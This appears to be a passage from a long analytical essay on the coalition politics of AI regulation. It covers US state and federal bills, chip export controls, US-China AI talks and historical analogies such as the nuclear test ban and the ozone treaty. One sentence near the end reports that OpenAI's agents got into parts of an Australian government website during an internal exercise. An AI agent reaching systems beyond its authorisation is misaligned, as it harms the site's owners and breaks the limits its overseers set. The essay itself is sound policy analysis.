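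Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 55 seats in January, so they will probably need Republican votes for any strong safety law, which President Trump could still veto. The single national law that Leading the Future wants would also need 60 votes.

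## How mixed alliances form and split

Neither side in the dispute over AI rules has enough natural supporters to win 60 votes in the Senate, so each has to recruit groups with other aims. Together, such groups can block a proposal much more easily than they can pass one. The economists who opposed the American supersonic airliner, for example, never had to agree on what the government should do with the money instead.

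Suppose six groups read a bill with five clauses, and each group has a 90% chance of finding any one clause acceptable. Each group then has a 41% chance of disliking at least one clause, so two or three of the six will probably oppose the bill. The chance that all six accept all five clauses is 4%. Those opposed can object to different clauses and still ask legislators for the same vote.

Groups often accept a clause they dislike in return for one they want, which makes agreement less rare than it would otherwise be. But somebody has to negotiate these trades, and a change that satisfies one group can lose the support of another.

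### A climate plan that companies helped to write

In January 2007, ten large companies and four environmental groups founded the US Climate Action Partnership. The companies included General Electric, DuPont, BP America and Duke Energy, a utility that burned a lot of coal. The companies expected Congress to limit greenhouse gases eventually and wanted to influence how. The environmental groups hoped that business support would bring Republican votes.

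Two years later the partnership published a detailed plan for a cap-and-trade system. The government would limit total emissions, and companies would need a tradable allowance for every tonne they emitted. Many allowances would be free at first. If allowances cost $15 each, a company that emits 100 million tonnes a year would pay $1.5 billion. With 80 million free allowances it would pay only $300 million, but it would still gain $15 from each tonne it cut.

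On 26 June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The bill drew heavily on a plan from the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of companies and environmental groups. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which did not belong to the partnership, thought the bill too weak. In February 2010 BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership, and ConocoPhillips complained that the legislation treated oil refiners unfairly. Senate leaders gave up on passing a climate bill that July without holding a vote.

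The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the partnership had misjudged the Republicans. Its members bargained with each other and with congressional leaders, and assumed that Republicans would follow business. By 2009 Republican politicians had more to fear from conservative activists and primary voters. The partnership had no organised supporters in their districts to counter them, and its complicated bill gave ordinary people little to campaign for. Skocpol preferred selling the allowances and returning the money to citizens in equal payments. She contrasted the climate bill with President Obama's health reform, which a national network of unions and local groups supported and which became law in March 2010.

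Joseph Romm, a physicist who wrote about climate policy, instead blamed Obama for putting health reform first and never pushing hard for the climate bill in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) offered evidence that lobbying also contributed to the bill's failure. They used share prices to estimate which companies the bill would help or hurt, and compared these estimates with lobbying records. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. They estimated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

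Skocpol's comparison supports only part of her argument. Health reform passed without any Republican votes, so its popular network may have held Democrats together but did not win over Republicans. The climate bill also lost Democrats from states that depended on coal, and a deep recession made higher energy prices hard to defend anywhere. Still, the partnership's companies clearly could not deliver the Republican votes its environmental members had hoped for.

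### California tries twice

Mixed alliances formed on both sides of California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers over severe harm.

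AI safety groups supported the bill, along with the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. So did the National Organization for Women and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of its members. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital investors opposed it, as did academics who feared it would lead developers to stop releasing open models. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

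Sceptics of AI rules have found unusual allies. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a British parliamentary report that cited both the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. The two rarely agree on technology policy, but both warned of regulatory capture by large AI companies.

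In August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from his bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both chambers then passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous in some uses.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so that objection can hardly have been decisive. Wiener had left out the shutdown requirement and the liability for severe harm. Legislators also removed outside audits, which an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. The final law mostly requires disclosure, and developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

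Signing SB 53 was also politically safer for Newsom than signing SB 1047 would have been. After vetoing SB 1047, he had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped lead the group, had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53, and even Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. Some industry groups still objected.

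Wiener kept most of his allies and won over some opponents with SB 53, but he made a major concession by dropping SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Under SB 53, a developer can release such a model as long as it is honest about its precautions.

### The vote against a pause on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The groups that opposed the provision had different reasons and want different things from a federal law.

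| Group | Why it opposed the pause | What it wants from AI law |
|---|---|---|
| **Unions**, such as the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters | States were writing rules on driverless lorries and automated management | Limits on automated firing and surveillance, and a say in how employers use AI |
| **Child-safety groups**, such as Common Sense Media | States were acting against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that befriend children | Age checks and legal duties for chatbot companies |
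| **Artists**, including SAG-AFTRA and Nashville musicians | Tennessee had banned unauthorised imitations of people's voices in 2024 | Consent and payment for the use of their work, voices and faces |
| **Religious and social conservatives**, such as the American Principles Project | They saw the pause as a favour to companies that harm families | Limits on AI companions and pornography |
| **State officials**, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors | They would have lost powers they already used | Freedom to keep writing and enforcing their own laws |
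| **Groups focused on catastrophic risk**, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | Congress had passed no safety law of its own | Safety plans, outside audits and incident reports from the largest developers |

This alliance nearly split when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the main Senate supporter of the pause on state AI laws. The pause would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on children and on artists' likenesses. If the exemptions had satisfied the groups concerned with children and artists, the rest of the alliance might have lost. But critics pointed out that the exemptions did not apply to laws that put an "undue" burden on AI, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day.

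The final count makes the alliance look stronger than it was, because by then the pause was certain to lose and even Cruz voted to remove it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that Silicon Valley's allies in the Trump administration gave up early once the issue became prominent. That November, Republicans in Congress tried to revive the pause (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again.

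### A stronger federal law in exchange for state powers

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released on 4 June 2026, offered safety groups a trade, whereas the ten-year pause had offered them nothing in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the bill. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept pre-emption of state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her.

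Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also included whistleblower protections and a system of independent verifiers.

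In return, states would have been unable to regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still have regulated how people used them. The ban would have covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Artists can use these summaries to find out whose work a company has copied.

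Technology companies praised the limits on states, while consumer groups criticised them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions also objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In a 16 June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

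Groups focused on catastrophic risk also rejected the draft, although it would have written much of what they had won in the states into federal law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophe but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaced.

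In *The Flood*, Leicht suggests two tactical reasons for the rejection: the groups expected a better offer later, and they had made commitments to the allies who helped them defeat the ten-year pause. Most of those allies would never have given up state laws on children or work in exchange for rules on a few large developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan in her home state. By Leicht's account, the advertisements omitted the draft's safety rules, and one ended with images of a vigil for dead children.

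### The revised bill

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes much narrower pre-emption. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk (transparency, outside audits and incident reports). They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

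Some safety rules also became stronger. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier, who could see their unredacted records at any time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after finding that the risk remained.

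The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its pre-emption was too broad, but it called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the same office, Encode's general counsel called the bill "meaningfully better" but said that important issues remained. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, which matters because the new regulator would have 180 days just to write the main rules. A sponsor naturally collects favorable comments, but the reservations suggest that the praise was sincere.

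Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protection, which safety groups and unions both wanted, but the revision dropped it.

### Where pre-emption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other methods President Trump has tried. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission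 proposed a policy statement declaring that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, Congress or an agency using powers that Congress gave it can do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission has no such power here. The courts have not settled the question in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law, because the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

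The White House can also stop state laws without pre-empting them. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that defying the White House over AI hurt him little with Republican voters.

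On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption into a floor, so that state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within five. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

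A federal floor gives companies much less than they want. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that the real question was "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers expects differing state rules to hurt small businesses most. That is a fair point about AI law in general, but the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt only rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, which few small businesses develop.

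Schruers's association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis puts the number of state AI bills in 2025 at 1,134, of which 131 became law. The number of laws better indicates how many rules companies face, although many of those laws probably apply to only a few companies.

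Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives in the next Congress. If all of them support a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, so a veto is a real possibility.

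### Where the allies' demands conflict

The groups that defeated the pause disagree most about how much a federal law should cover. A law covering only the ten largest AI developers could give catastrophic-risk groups most of what they want, but it would do nothing for a warehouse worker whose schedule depends on a small company's software, or for parents worried about a chatbot built on an older model.

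State officials may be easier to satisfy. Fiefia opposes broad pre-emption and told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility roughly this way, but it would still have barred the core of Fiefia's own Utah bill unless Congress adopted Trahan's floor.

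Some demands conflict directly. Privacy groups want companies to collect less personal information, but a website can hardly check a child's age without collecting some. Schruers pointed to state laws that already conflict in this way. Civil rights groups want rules against discrimination by algorithms, but many conservatives regard such rules as political interference. Unions are divided as well, because building workers want jobs on data centre sites, while Senator Bernie Sanders, long an ally of the labour movement, has proposed a national moratorium on new data centres.

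Artists and safety groups need different things from the same companies. Anthropic, which funds campaigns for safety laws, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. A safety group could lose Anthropic's support if it demands payment for all training data, but artists have little reason to help a group that ignores the issue.

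Politicians outside the United States show little sign of the alliance between left and right that defeated the pause. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to classify speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55% promoted adoption and investment, and 22% favoured regulation or restriction. The radical left was the most restrictive. Radical-right parties sided with mainstream conservatives in favour of adoption, although workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The study covers only AI and work, so radical-right parties could still join the left over children or deepfakes.

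### Bargain with industry or build a popular alliance?

Leicht wants safety groups to bargain with the "tech right", the Silicon Valley figures with influence in the Trump administration. He argues that the tech right has money and access but few voters of its own, so it has a reason to compromise as AI becomes a bigger election issue. If safety groups help to drive it out, he expects populists who understand the technology less well to replace it. He would trade federal pre-emption of state AI laws for serious rules on the most advanced models.

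Leicht also worries about politicians who care about safety but disagree with the existing alliance on copyright or jobs. If groups run advertisements against anyone who proposes a compromise, these politicians may avoid the subject. He wants several safety organisations that can each appeal to different parts of both parties, even if they sometimes fight each other. He admits that he liked the June draft and that it would probably never have passed.

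The Climate Action Partnership shows the risk of relying on such a bargain. Its companies negotiated a detailed plan, but some left when the terms no longer suited them, and the rest could not win enough senators' support. AI companies could likewise accept pre-emption and then lobby to weaken the federal rules. A deal could protect safety groups against this by keeping state laws in force until federal inspectors were at work, as AVERI proposed.

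Supporters of a broad popular alliance argue that people who worry about jobs, children or catastrophe all want to limit the power of the same few companies, and that together they can reach voters whom experts on AI risk can't. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Leicht takes this case seriously, because Democrats will probably lead any effort to regulate AI and can't easily build a majority against unions and child-safety groups.

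So far, the broad alliance has mainly blocked proposals. Leicht doubts that it could agree on a law, because its members share little beyond opposition to pre-emption. A law that satisfied them all might cover work, children, copyright and catastrophic risks, and would give every industry that uses AI a reason to oppose it. If the alliance comes to look like part of the Democratic Party, it will also have more trouble winning over the Republican senators it needs.

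Refusing the June draft brought safety groups better terms. The scope of pre-emption shrank within seven weeks, and by November Trahan had proposed to let stricter state laws survive. The refusal was not the only cause, since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July and Democrats won both chambers in November. The new terms are also worse for industry, which may be why Obernolte has not signed on.

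Whether to wait for a stronger law depends on how soon the harm comes. Suppose a deal this year has a 20% chance of passing and would prevent 60% of the harm AI would cause over ten years. Waiting two years gives a 25% chance of a law that prevents 90% of the harm from then on, but only if nobody has pushed the weaker deal first. If the harm is spread evenly over the ten years, the deal prevents 12% of it on average and waiting prevents 18%. If half of the harm comes in the first two years, waiting prevents only 11%, slightly less than the deal.

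Some proposals don't require a choice between the two strategies. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also serve other groups' goals, such as preparing for attacks on power grids or improving the government's ability to monitor AI. She insists that the other benefits be real, because advocates should not promote a safety policy under false pretences. Whistleblower protection meets this condition, since it helps unions protect their members and helps safety groups learn what happens inside AI companies. Both Fiefia's bill in Utah and the draft that safety groups rejected in June would have protected whistleblowers.

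## Foreign rivals, armed forces and treaties

A safety coalition that proposes a good rule and has many supporters can still lose if legislators think another country will carry on without it. American officials backed a supersonic airliner partly because they feared losing the market to Concorde. Senators opposed the Kyoto Protocol partly because it exempted China and India.

The fear is sometimes reasonable. The safety rule in the first example would prevent $1 billion of harm a year at a cost of $400 million. Suppose foreign firms that ignore the rule take a quarter of the market, and their products endanger the same people. The rule then prevents only $750 million of harm. Domestic manufacturers spend $300 million on compliance because they produce less, and the country loses another $200 million in profits and wages. The net benefit falls from $600 million to $250 million. If the foreign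 firms take half the market, the rule leaves the country $100 million worse off.

A plausible foreign rival is enough to make some legislators hesitate, and it lets a company present its own interest as the nation's. Rivalry also brings in the armed forces, and politicians are usually reluctant to overrule generals on defence.

Governments have dealt with this problem mainly by giving powerful domestic opponents something in return for their consent, putting countries that stay outside an agreement at a disadvantage, and finding ways to check that members keep their promises.

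### A test ban the generals could accept

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive dust, or fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Fallout from large tests also spread around the world. It contained strontium-90, which cows took in with grass and children took in with milk. Starting in 1958, researchers in St. Louis collected about 300,000 baby teeth and found much more strontium in the teeth of children born after the big tests.

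The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the others followed. Talks on a complete ban stalled over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which suspected inspectors of spying, offered no more than three.

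In July 1963 the negotiators solved this by leaving out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such explosions from outside the others' borders, so none had to admit inspectors.

President Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Letters to Congress at first ran about fifteen to one against it, but by September about four in five Americans polled supported it. Many senators wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, who had opposed a complete ban.

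The Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which they called safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better equipment for detecting Soviet tests. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. Kennedy promised to meet the conditions, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if 15 of those 80 senators had voted against it.

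This was the kind of compensation Oye and Maxwell recommend, except that Kennedy gave weapons programmes instead of cash. The United States carried out about 700 more tests by 1992, roughly twice as many as before the treaty, and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 500. The treaty therefore did little to slow the development of new weapons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had frightened most people more than anything else about testing. Public interest in a ban on all nuclear tests then declined, while the weapons laboratories kept their budgets and their reasons to oppose one. France and China never signed the treaty, which imposed no penalty on countries outside it. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

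Compensation does not always work, either. In the 1990s President Clinton offered the weapons laboratories about $4.5 billion a year to maintain warheads without testing them, and the Joint Chiefs supported a treaty banning all tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Most Republicans doubted that the United States could detect small tests or rely on untested warheads, and the Joint Chiefs' support did not change their minds.

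### A fund and a trade barrier

DuPont's change of position helped bring the United States into the Montreal Protocol, but it gave poorer countries no reason to join. In 1987 China and India used few CFCs per person, and hundreds of millions of their people still hoped to buy their first refrigerator. If both countries had stayed out and built CFC factories, they could have offset much of the members' cuts in CFCs.

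The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China wanted money as well. In 1990 the members set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It had $160 million for the first three years, and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund's committee needs a majority among both donors and recipients to make a decision, so neither side can dictate to the other. The committee also refused to pay for converting any factory built after July 1995, so that nobody would build one just to be paid for closing it.

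The treaty also limited trade with countries that had not joined. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A non-member could ask for an exemption if it could show that it followed the same limits.

A hypothetical example shows how the two measures work together. A country would have to spend $100 million to give up CFCs, but its people would gain only $20 million from the extra ozone, so joining the treaty would leave it $80 million worse off.

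| | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fund and no trade limits** | $80 million | Nothing | Stay out |
| **The fund pays $70 million** | $10 million | Nothing | Stay out |
| **Trade limits cost it $40 million in exports** | $80 million | $40 million | Stay out |
| **Both** | $10 million | $40 million | Join |

The penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. If the country earns $60 million from refrigerator exports and members buy two-thirds of them, it loses $40 million by staying out. If members buy only a tenth, it loses $6 million and would rather stay out, even with the fund. The fund costs money each time a country joins because of it, but a trade barrier never has to be used if every country joins to avoid it.

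By 2009 every UN member had joined, a first for a UN treaty. Members have cut their production and use of the chemicals it controls by about 99% from 1990 levels. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits much of the participation to the trade limits. China and India had openly bargained for the fund, while South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, had more to fear from losing trade. Substitutes also became cheaper in those years, so nobody can say exactly how much each measure contributed.

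Members report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air, which makes cheating hard to hide for long. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

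CFCs were easier to restrict because companies could make substitutes for them and no army became stronger by using more of them. Other technologies lack some of these advantages.

### The alliance behind the chip controls

AI has no comparable treaty, but the United States already limits trade in the specialised chips that its rivals need to train the most capable models. Only a few companies design these chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China.

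Two groups with different aims support these limits. Security hawks, including many Republicans in Congress, want to keep powerful AI away from the Chinese armed forces. Many AI safety groups want to lengthen American companies' lead so that the companies have time to be careful. This argument follows from Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for the limits together in The Wall Street Journal.

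Some supporters would also gain commercially. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and American companies can buy the chips that stay in America. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it too, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

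The alliance would probably split over how to use a longer lead. If the controls increased it from six months to twelve, a safety group might want to use the extra six months for tests before the next big training run, but a hawk would see that as wasting the time the controls had gained. The two can avoid this argument while they are only asking for controls.

Chip makers say the controls defeat their own purpose. Jensen Huang, the founder of Nvidia, the leading chip designer, called them a failure in May 2025. He argued that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they couldn't buy American ones, and that Nvidia would lose these customers, who would also stop depending on its software. Nvidia also funds research on the next generation of chips from its sales. It would earn billions of dollars from open trade with China, so its interest in this argument is as clear as Anthropic's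 in the opposite one.

President Trump accepts part of Nvidia's argument. He said in November 2026 that China would make its own chips if America didn't sell them, though he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, offers some evidence on this dispute. The H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls have gained the United States time, but allowing sales has not kept China dependent on American chips. Nvidia could answer that China had already learned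 from years of restrictions not to rely on it.

### Current chip policy

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls on chip exports. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

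Administration officials disagree about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured it, while Bessent has been more cautious. Although the Commerce Department issued the November rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent does not expect the policy on Nvidia's exports to change further. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

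A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade limits by joining the treaty, but China can't escape the chip controls by accepting a safety rule. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't give those developers a reason to be more careful. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would probably lose the hawks' support.

### What the United States and China have agreed

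The US and Chinese governments have so far kept chips out of their talks on AI safety. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls.

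Xi visited Washington a few days later. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred name for the technology. China published nearly the same text the next day but called the talks an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange was promised "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

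It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later neither government had announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but English-language press reports of the summit don't mention a separate session. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

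Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI launch major military actions by itself. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would go further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

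Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. A day earlier, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He may see a deal between two presidents as different from regulation by an international body. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

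The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. During an internal exercise in June, OpenAI's agents got into parts of an Australian government website. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a prompt warning could help them. But the governments have not said who would staff the channel or which incidents they would have to report. They also lack a shared understanding of how to respond, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes.

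### Checking a promise about AI

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer to press a button looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the requirement to wait.

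A limit on large training runs might be easier to check, because they need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so nobody could collect a secret supply.

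Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has one million chips, and a developer uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the forbidden ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they would catch the developer about 95% of the time. But if the 10,000 chips are in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, the inspectors won't find any of them, however many other chips they check.

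Inspectors would also come close to valuable secrets, as they did in the factories covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any fixed limit on chips would allow more dangerous models over time. Chip controls may make a limit harder to verify, because if China builds its own chip industry, foreign suppliers' records will no longer show how many chips it has.

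### Does restraint hand over the lead?

One country could slow down alone without a treaty that both sides can check, but Bessent thinks this would be dangerous. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls the American labs' lead "our shield" against foreign AI, including Chinese models that hackers use for cyberattacks.

The history of the hydrogen bomb supports his argument. In 1949 a panel of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States not to develop the weapon, but Truman went ahead anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, later wrote in his memoirs that American restraint would have changed nothing, because Soviet leaders were already committed and would have taken it for a trick or stupidity.

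Biological weapons are an even better test, because the United States did stop when President Nixon ended its programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. American restraint gave the Soviet Union a lead, but the lead was of little use because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

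Other rivals were weaker than feared, or were pursuing a technology that was not worth having. American scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they thought Germany might build one first, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that the German project was far behind. After Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner, Britain and France won the market with Concorde but sold it only to their own national airlines. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

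Restraint by one country has also sometimes led a rival to show restraint. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and within two months the Soviet Union had signed the test ban. It probably agreed because it also wanted to limit fallout, save money and keep other countries from getting the bomb.

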